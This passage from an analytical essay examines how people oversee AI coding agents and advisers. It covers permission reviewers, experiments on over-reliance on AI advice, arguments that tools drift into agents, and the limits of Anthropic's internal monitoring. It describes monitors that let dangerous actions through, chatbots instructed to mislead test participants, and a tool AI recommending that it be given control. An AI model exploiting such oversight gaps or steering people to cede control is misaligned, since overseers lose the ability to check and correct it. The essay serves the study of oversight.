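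Anthropic also removes most of what the commands return, so the reviewer in the payment job would never see the shop's list of orders and couldn't tell a repeated charge from a second purchase. It might block the refunds because the developer had never asked for any. If the developer had written "refund everyone we charged twice", it could reasonably let them all through, including the ones nobody was owed. The reviewer mainly judges whether the agent has permission to act, not whether the action is a good idea. The planning decision about whom to refund stays with whoever made it, which may be the agent.

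Even permission can be hard to judge. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions the reviewer had let through, it found that the reviewer had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for example, doesn't clearly authorize overwriting the project's shared history.

The reviewer follows rules that people have written, and Anthropic's documentation divides that work among several of them:

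| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The fixed instructions for interpreting an action and the user's consent, and the default list of what to block |
| An organization's administrators | Which systems count as trusted, extra rules for everyone, and actions that must never run |
| A developer | Personal additions, including exceptions to some of the administrators' rules |
| Whoever is giving the instructions | Requests specific enough to lift some blocks: "force-push this branch" will do, but "clean up the repo" won't |

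The criterion for tool use has to specify a person, and the table lists the candidates. An administrator who forbids an action is like the manager who capped refunds, and does influence what the agent does. But the administrator decides on a whole class of actions in advance, without seeing the case where the rule is wrong. The developer might see that case, but only if something draws their attention to it. Developers can restore a prompt for particular commands, such as those that publish code, and the reviewer then leaves those decisions to them. The reviewer also returns control to the developer after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The developer then faces the same kind of prompt as before, and the results from Yan's second group suggest that this may go badly.

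Writing rules in advance may not settle much either. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. The assistant carried out an average of 4.2 of its seven unrequested actions in this group, compared with 2.8 where people decided on everything and 3.2 where the AI reviewer chose what to ask. The participants were ordinary people imagining an assistant's day, and an administrator whose job includes setting rules may be more willing to commit to them.

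Users who don't write their own rules rely on the product's defaults. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that people often had to choose between constant prompts and AI reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Claude Code, which wasn't one of the five, does print its reviewer's rules on request.

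A flight crew also relies on figures that somebody else worked out, but everyone who looks up the same weight on a speed card gets the same figures. The reviewer's rules are written in ordinary English, and a model has to interpret them for each new command, so even the person who wrote a rule can't be certain what it will block.

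## What changes when the same assistant advises or acts

A developer who switches a coding agent from Plan mode to Auto mode changes its role but not the model. If whether an AI is a tool or an agent depends on how people and machines divide the work, changing only the role should change whose judgment determines the result. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a bargaining game in which the same AI negotiator served as an adviser, a coach or a delegate.

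### One negotiator in three roles

People recruited online played a trading game in groups of three. The results cover the 81 groups (243 people) in which every member finished. Each player held colored chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined it. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they gained by trading.

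Every group played three games in random order, one with the AI in each role. The adviser recommended a move and gave its reasons, and the player could submit the move, change it or ignore it. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate chose and made a move, which the player couldn't veto. By Karnofsky's definition, the adviser and the coach are tools and the delegate is an agent. In all three games, players could also take any turn without the AI.

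The negotiator ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions that made it a better trader than most people. In simulated games with only AI players, it captured 59.5% of the largest gain the group could have made. In an earlier baseline experiment, groups of people without AI had captured 53.7%. The human players didn't know that the AI was better than they were.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
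|---|---|---|---|
| Offers for which players used the AI | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Replies to offers for which players used it | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Effect on the offer when they did | 70.6% submitted the AI's offer unchanged | 30.5% changed their own offer | The AI's offer always went out |
| Players who would choose this role again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Change in the group's gain, compared with no AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |

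The remaining 21.4% of players wanted no AI at all. Players preferred the adviser by a wide margin, although groups did best with the delegate. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10) after Zhu and colleagues corrected for comparing three roles with the baseline. Their abstract still describes it as significant.

The assistant's role changed how much of the play came from the AI, though less than the role names suggest. Multiplying the first and third rows of the table shows that about 39% of offers in the adviser games were the AI's own, unchanged, compared with 48.5% in the delegate games. In the coach games, the AI's comments altered only about 13% of offers. Players who had already decided whether to accept someone else's offer kept to their decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite. The coach and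 the adviser are both tools, but on this measure they differ more from each other than the adviser does from the delegate. It seems to matter a great deal whether people form a view before they see the AI's.

The assistant's role also changed which decisions players made. Players chose whether to hand over the turn to the delegate, but had no say in the offer it then made. With the adviser, they could also judge each offer, and they changed it about 29% of the time.

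### Why the delegate's groups may have done better

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People tend to make small, even trades, such as one chip for one chip, which seem fair but miss possible gains. They can ignore the AI's bolder offers or make them more like these trades when it is an adviser or a coach, but not when it acts as their delegate.

The reported figures only partly fit this. When another player accepted an AI-assisted offer, the two sides together gained an average of 3.20 in the adviser games and 3.29 in the delegate games. The adviser figure includes offers that players had edited, so the editing can't have done much harm. The large difference was in the offers people made without help, which produced 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games.

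The delegate's offers may have improved the trading for everyone, but players accepted almost the same number of AI-assisted offers in the adviser games without any such benefit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that good bargainers may also have been more likely to play by themselves when the only alternative was to give up the whole decision. Time pressure may have mattered too, because the AI took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn to answer, and players with an adviser or a coach then needed time to read and respond.

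The experiment is therefore better evidence about who made the decisions than about which role works best. It also covers one short game among strangers, and balanced trades may be worth more than they earned here if the same people have to deal with each other again.

### When the advice is wrong

In the bargaining game, players often ignored advice that would probably have helped them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied the opposite failure, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They call this cognitive surrender.

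The researchers used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

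People opened the chat for a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. By the criterion, they reversed the AI 20.2% of the time when they had good reason to and 7.3% of the time when they didn't, so their responsiveness was about 0.13. This is close to the rough figure of 0.11 for the testers who met a planted dangerous command.

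The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those people would have given the tempting answer anyway. A fairer measure is how accuracy compares with that of people who had no AI. The third experiment, with 450 people, provides the same comparison and adds a second group, who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right:

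| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | AI giving correct advice | AI giving faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These figures include questions for which people could have opened the chat but didn't. In the first experiment, access to faulty advice lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points. Even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without.

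With payment and feedback, people rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time instead of 20.0%, and also followed correct advice more often, so their responsiveness rose from about 0.08 to 0.35. But they also became better at answering alone, so following faulty advice hurt their performance more. Compared with having no AI, access to faulty advice lowered their performance by 12 points without payment and feedback and by 19 points with them.

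The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. They did worse overall, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its faulty advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% and 75%). So the hurried developer might still have approved the refund plan with more time.

### Whether money or feedback makes people more careful

Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Later experiments varied each one separately, using other kinds of questions.

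Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the financial incentives in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

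In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 3%. In another, AI access reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI asked for its advice slightly less often and got 17% right, still well below the 33% for people without AI.

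When people had AI, reminding them of the money before every question raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% without AI. The AI's answers had the same effect when they appeared without anyone asking for them.

Declining to answer may be the most useful decision for someone who doesn't know. In the payment job, the equivalent is to leave the old charges alone until somebody has checked the orders. A developer who would have waited if the plan hadn't mentioned refunds may approve them once the plan gives a definite rule.

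Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects people's reliance on an AI assistant. Participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. The assigned answers were always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Participants who got no feedback followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time.

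People can learn whether an AI deserves their trust, but apparently only if someone tells them when it was wrong. Even that may not be enough when they are unsure. In the first of the four experiments, 123 students received feedback throughout, and their last conversation was about a question they had little confidence in answering. Of those whose assistant had been wrong all four times before, 61% still adopted its answer. They had noticed its errors, since they rated it as wrong much more often than students with a reliable assistant did.

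But they couldn't tell why it was wrong. They rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, although Jones and colleagues had told the assistant to argue for false answers. Karnofsky had hoped that a tool, unlike an oracle with its own goals, would make mistakes but have no reason to deceive. If users can't distinguish a mistaken report from a deceptive one, they can't confirm that they have such a tool by reading its reports.

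### Delegating without saying so

Suppose two players in the bargaining game each send out the AI's offer of seven red chips for three green. One presses a button that lets the delegate act. The other receives the offer from the adviser and submits it without thinking. Both let the AI decide what to offer, but only the first player is recorded as delegating, while the second is recorded as taking advice and then acting.

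The same is true of someone who copies the chatbot's answer about the bat and ball. Shaw and Nave chose at random whether the chatbot would be right, so they can say that this person would have submitted the other answer if the chatbot had given it. The person's own grasp of the problem made no difference. This is the same case, *u*(*A*) = *A*, as the driver who follows every direction from a phone.

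Someone who knowingly delegates decisions to an AI can choose which ones to hand over, limit what the AI may do, and check the results. The manager who capped refunds at $20 did this. A person who thinks they made the decision themselves has no reason to take these precautions, and may feel surer of the result than if they had worked alone. Shaw and Nave similarly distinguish surrender from "offloading", the deliberate use of an aid such as a calculator, and note that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

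Some people who accepted a wrong answer presumably worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, especially as the wrong answers were chosen to be tempting. This is a different failure from accepting an answer without examining it, and better explanations of the problem might help these people more than a reminder to pay attention. Both groups get the same low score under the criterion. Shaw and Nave infer surrender mainly from what people answered, so we can't tell from their follow rates how many people were in each group.

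### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

A person and an AI system might do better together than either would alone if each catches the other's mistakes. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed over 100 experiments on this question. It set a demanding standard, since the pair had to outperform the better of the two, not just the unaided person. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that pairs can fall short of this standard even when the AI improves the person's accuracy. They also note that only a small subset of the experiments handed decisions to the AI outright.

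Shaw and Nave's results make it easy to see how a pair can fall short. Their chatbot was right about half the time. Averaging the correct and faulty cases in the first experiment, people with access to it answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 46% for people alone and roughly 50% for the chatbot. The pair barely improved on the better of the two. With payment and feedback, people with AI got 63% right and people without it got 64%, so access to the chatbot had stopped being useful at all. Yet someone in the first experiment who took all the correct advice, and did as well as an unaided person on the other questions, would have scored about 73%:

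```
0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 45.8% = 72.9%
```

The potential gain was therefore large, and people missed most of it because they couldn't tell good advice from bad.

In newer work, Zhu and colleagues used the same model in all three conditions, one of which was outright delegation, so differences between roles can't come from differences in the AI's ability. Groups with a delegate captured about 62% of the possible gain, slightly more than the AI players captured by themselves in simulation. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that these groups beat the better of people or AI alone. Zhu and colleagues also measured effects on other people, which experiments with one person and one AI can't do. In a shop, those other people would include the customers who receive refunds and the colleagues who have to explain them.

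A pair's overall score of 51% could come from people who judge every answer moderately well, or from people who copy whatever they read from a chatbot that is right half the time. Researchers can tell these apart only by comparing cases where the advice was correct with cases where it was faulty, which Shaw and Nave made possible by varying its accuracy.

### What people say they want to hand over

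Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks from nine areas of life, with each person rating one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. In 15% of the answers, people wanted the AI to do the whole task, in 16% they wanted it to do none of it, and in the rest they wanted it to do part of it.

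People's willingness to hand over tasks varied a good deal by area. It was highest for travel and communication and lowest for mental health and emotional support, where 32% of answers were "none". People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more or had already used it for that task, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

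People also described in their own words how they wanted the AI to work. They asked for help or guidance in about 66% of these answers, for the AI to do the task itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. One person wanted an agent that would find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favor "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. But people explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the answers. The question didn't ask about approval, so people who left it out may still want it. Even so, 8.8% is low for a right that many designs treat as the main protection.

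These wishes are hard to compare with behavior because the people and tasks differ from study to study. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, and over half used a language model at least daily. The bargaining game, however, allows us to compare preferences and behavior within one group of people. More than twice as many players said they preferred the adviser to the delegate, and many of them valued keeping control. Yet during the games, players used the delegate for almost as many of their offers as the adviser. People's preference for a role is therefore a poor guide to how much they will rely on it.

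People can also want the final say without using it well. Everyone in Shaw and Nave's experiments had the final say over every answer, and most of those who received faulty advice followed it. In the bargaining game, people used their control more freely but may have lost money by doing so. Someone who asks for an AI that only advises could end up with either result. They probably want their decision to improve the outcome, which depends on whether they can recognize bad advice.

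Travel was the area people were most willing to hand over. A traveler may not care who picks the seat but care very much about the date, and a survey answer that the AI should do "a lot" of the booking doesn't show which of these choices the AI should make. The coding logs record particular decisions, but not which of them the developer wanted to make.

### What experiments and usage records can each tell us

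Experimenters can measure responsiveness because they can decide in advance which advice will be wrong, whereas ordinary usage records usually don't show which approvals were mistakes.

Experimenters can also assign roles at random, whereas users of Claude Code choose their own settings. In the bargaining game, every player had access to all three roles, one per game, in random order. This makes it much harder to attribute differences in behavior between roles to the kind of person who prefers each one.

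Experimenters gain control by giving up some realism. Half of the advice in Shaw and Nave's experiment was faulty, as was nearly all of the advice in Marcoccia and colleagues'. A coding agent that failed so often would soon lose its users, and a person who meets one serious mistake a month may be much less alert than someone who has just caught three. On the other hand, developers can check an agent's work using colleagues, documentation and tests, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had to rely on memory. Laboratory error rates could therefore be too high or too low for real work, so we can't assume that developers accept 80% of their agents' bad plans.

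Usage records cover the work people actually do, with their own money and code at risk. They show which jobs people bring to an agent, when they switch modes, and what they do hours into a project. They can also reveal decisions that no experimenter thought to include, such as an agent adding refunds to a job about duplicate charges. Because the records accumulate over months, researchers can use them to track changes that take longer than a one-hour session to appear, including any loss of skill.

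The two methods can be combined. Developers who agreed to take part could work on their own projects while a researcher randomly assigned the agent's mode for each job. Occasionally, the researcher would replace a sound plan with a flawed one and block it if the developer approved it. For the payment service, the flawed plan might refund customers who had bought the same item twice. The researcher could then see whether developers objected when they had real work to finish.

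## Whether people keep their share of the judgment over time

A developer who reads every refund plan this year may read few of them next year. The agent may become so reliable that reading seems a waste of time, or the shop may lose business to competitors whose developers don't stop to read. Even a developer who keeps reading may get worse at spotting mistakes after months without tracing a payment fault by hand.

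### Why a tool might not stay one

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, gives an economic reason to expect agents to replace tools. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed of decisions.

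Suppose the coding agent takes 20 minutes to prepare a plan and the developer takes 10 minutes to read it. If the agent then becomes ten times faster, the job takes 12 minutes instead of 30:

```
before:  20 + 10 = 30 minutes, of which reading is 33%
after:    2 + 10 = 12 minutes, of which reading is 83%
```

Skipping the reading would once have saved a third of the time, and now it saves five-sixths. The temptation to skip grows as the agent improves, even if its plans contain as many mistakes as before. It also depends on how much harm a delay does. A trading firm can lose money in a fraction of a second, but most refunds can wait a few hours.

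People may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, where each player is a person with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games from about 2007, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess has an agreed definition of winning, though, while the refund decision depends partly on how the shop wants to treat its customers, which an agent doesn't learn by getting better at programming.

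Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns and reasons better when it can choose its own data and computations. A medical trial that adapts to its early results can reach an answer with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, a neural network can do better if it can concentrate on the relevant part of an image, pick the most informative examples to train on, or compute for longer on hard questions. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help, because it can always decline to act and just report.

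Gwern's argument is a good one against Karnofsky's idea of a tool whose data is fixed in advance. It is weaker against having a person approve important actions, because many of the choices Gwern lists have no effect outside the computer. A coding agent that decides which logs to read can still stop and report before it refunds a customer. Gathering information is harder to separate from acting when the best way to learn is to try something on real customers.

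Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI might recommend that people turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask it for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so for almost any goal the best plan could be to let the AI pursue it directly. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which might only require people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

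One commenter objected that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. That is true, but Google Maps searches only through routes, so handing over control is never among its options, while a coding agent has a much wider range of options. If the developer asks it in Plan mode how to stop double charging for good, it might propose to watch the payment logs permanently and refund duplicates as they appear. This proposal could be free of deception and might well be the best plan, yet the developer would give up hundreds of later decisions by approving it once. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time, a concern that doesn't depend on any assumption about the AI's goals.

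### How much of the work prediction can do

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's claim about intelligence. He argues that training a large model to predict existing data is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, and that such a model isn't an agent. He compares it to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. For a chatbot like GPT-3.5, he estimates that 99.9% of the computation went into the predictive model and the rest into a light adapter that made it useful in conversation. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't insist on a human in every loop.

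Later training has made the adapter heavier, as companies now use much more reinforcement learning. This has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of how fast AI is improving, links the recent speedup to this training. It predicted that progress would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the computing budget.

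A small amount of extra training can be enough to turn a predictor into something that edits files and sends refunds. Barak may be right that most of a model's knowledge comes from prediction, but that doesn't determine who makes the decisions. Gwern also noticed that GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Barak's reply is therefore better evidence that a capable non-agent is possible than that people will leave it as one. It also doesn't address the drawbacks of waiting for a person.

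### A "Tool World" and an "Agent World"

To put a number on the economic pressure, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organization RAND, modeled two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any job at least as well as an average person, and companies can add more of them by buying computing hardware. With the symbols simplified, total output *Y* in each is

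```
Tool World:   Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
Agent World:  Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + wM))^0.65
```

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers, *M* is the number of AI agents, and *w* is how many people's work each agent does, from 1 to 10. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, output would rise by about 57% before any change in capital or technology.

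Research makes the gap wider. In Tool World, AI adds between 10% and 90% to what each human researcher produces. In Agent World, every agent assigned to research counts as at least one more researcher, and better technology then raises everyone's output. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges:

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Average economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
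|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ended up about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World's economy was larger in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. Economies gained only a little when companies had agents do 10–50% of the research, and the largest gains came above 90%. If that is right, a country that stops halfway gets few of the benefits and has a strong reason to continue.

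Much of this result follows from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. By definition, human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that the safety problems are solved and that the economy adjusts without disruption. Sytsma treats the gap as an upper bound on what agents could offer, and estimates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP would justify doing without agents until 2045.

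The bigger problem for this question is that "tool" means something different in this model. Karnofsky's tool could do a month of research and leave a person to spend an hour deciding whether to act on it. That would raise the person's output far more than 90%, so it doesn't fit in Tool World, but it isn't an agent either. The model therefore estimates what an economy loses if AI can't replace workers. The loss from having a person approve what AI proposes could be much smaller, and these figures don't measure it.

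### More work behind each check

Even if people go on checking, each check may have to cover more as AI systems complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks task length with the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

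Suppose a job contains one decision worth reviewing for every ten minutes of skilled work, and the developer spends half an hour reviewing the result:

| | One-hour job | 27-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions to review | 6 | 162 |
| Time for each in a half-hour review | 5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Review time needed at 5 minutes each | 30 minutes | 13.5 hours |

A careful review of the longer job would take half as long as doing it by hand, so the developer will probably sample the work or rely on a summary. The work still needs review, because at the 50% horizon the agent fails half the time. The developer could ask for a check every hour instead, but would then have to stay available for 27 hours' worth of work, which the agent may finish in far less time.

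The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time also isn't a consistent measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

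The tasks AI can complete in real work may also be shorter than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the projection for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Part of the gap may come from the conversion Naam used, or from tasks in the companies' records that nobody could have completed.

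A second figure from OpenAI suggests a smaller gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They would therefore complete half of tasks that take around two hours, or a little more, compared with 27 hours in METR's estimate. Two hours of work is still a lot to judge from the finished result. Users had many more chances to object in the typical Claude Code session, which had about ten actions between prompts.

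### The research that Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much of its own AI development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

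IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude rated each type on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI that needs no people. AI counts as leading at the level where it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise. None of the work reached the top level, but over 90% was at least a collaboration.

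The obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude. The investigator and the judge probably share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. Conversations that changed a project's direction may also have left no record for either to find. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data, which would help.

The six-level scale can also exaggerate a change. Suppose AI did 70% of the work on many kinds of task in February and 80% in August, and the judge counts AI as leading once it does 75%. All of those tasks would move into the AI-led category together, so the share that AI led would rise sharply after a modest improvement. The increase from under 1% to 26% is too large to ignore, but it doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold.

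The scale also doesn't measure judgment. A researcher who asks for an experiment in one sentence, but would notice if the result rested on a bad assumption, has kept much of the judgment. The rating "AI-led" fits both that researcher and one who passes the result on without reading it.

Judging by Anthropic's oversight figures, people can read only a small share of what AI agents do. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor examined over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. These systems look for dangerous behavior rather than poor research, and the staff who started the jobs may read much more. But the software that ranks the transcripts almost entirely determines whether reviewers see the 50 that most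 need their attention.

An outside investigation by METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is roughly right, a company that made its agents wait for people would now lose a good deal of speed, as Gwern expected.

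### What people stop practicing

The worry that people will lose their skills is older than any of these systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered people who supervise automated factories and power plants. Designers regard these operators as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the rest to them. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when the job requires the most skill. But skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost the skill needed to step in.

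Bainbridge also thought that the automation of the time relied on skills its operators had learned by running plants by hand, experience their successors wouldn't have. She argued that when a computer makes decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person can't easily check them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She based these points on existing research and industrial practice, not on an experiment of her own. They imply that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

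Programmers who learn with AI may not get enough practice to begin with. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomized trial with 52 mostly junior programmers. All of them knew Python but not Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They each completed two short tasks with Trio, and half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the difference was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

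How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, typically scored 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it scored under 40%. Each group had only a few people, and they weren't randomly assigned, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't test what people remembered later. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and an agent that edits and tests the code by itself would leave people even less to practice.

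That result matters for responsiveness because a developer must be able to find errors to reverse an agent's decision when there is good reason to. It also shows why a successful job is poor evidence of responsiveness. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, argue that once AI can do part of a task, good work is not enough to infer that the person has learned anything. They would look instead at what the person can explain, adapt and do later with less help. In research they review, students who wrote with AI produced better essays but revised less on their own and gained no more knowledge of the subject.

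Most of the evidence on experienced workers is about effort. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly, and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. People reported thinking critically in about 59% of the examples. They reported it less often when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more often when they were more confident in their own.

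This fits the idea that trust leads people to stop checking, but the survey can't show that anyone lost a skill. It asked people only once about their own thinking, and someone may sensibly think less about a task that AI does well. Bainbridge described skills fading, Shen and Tamkin measured skills that people failed to acquire, and Lee and colleagues recorded effort that people said they had saved. None of them followed the same workers for years. A software company could do this with little effort by planting a flawed plan every few months and seeing whether its developers still caught it.

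### Moving up to larger decisions

People can lose one skill and gain a more useful one. Few programmers today could write the machine instructions their code turns into, and hardly anyone thinks programmers have lost control of their programs as a result. Lee and colleagues found signs of such a shift. People said they spent less effort on gathering information, solving problems and producing the work, and more on verifying what the AI gave them, fitting it to their needs and supervising.

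OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents handle increasingly complex tasks in the company's research, while people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. This is OpenAI's account of itself, and it doesn't measure how often people's decisions differ from what an agent recommended. But METR's tests give an independent reason to think people still have something to add. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow or difficult to define, as it is in choosing a research direction.

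Expertise helps in coding sessions too, and knowing the subject helped more there than a career in software. An accountant who understands bookkeeping, for example, would be able to spot a wrong refund. But nearly everyone in those sessions had learned their subject before agents could do much of it, so the figures don't show whether future accountants will acquire the same expertise. If agents do the bookkeeping as well as the programming, new accountants may face the problem Bainbridge foresaw for operators who had never run a plant by hand.

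Players in advanced chess moved up to a higher-level role, and for some years this won games, but the role shrank as the programs improved. Douer and Meyer's model also implies that the human role shrinks as the machine improves. People would keep a share only in decisions where they know something the machine doesn't, or where the answer depends partly on what they want. The refund policy is such a decision, but people would keep their share in it only if somebody at the shop still notices when the agent is making it.

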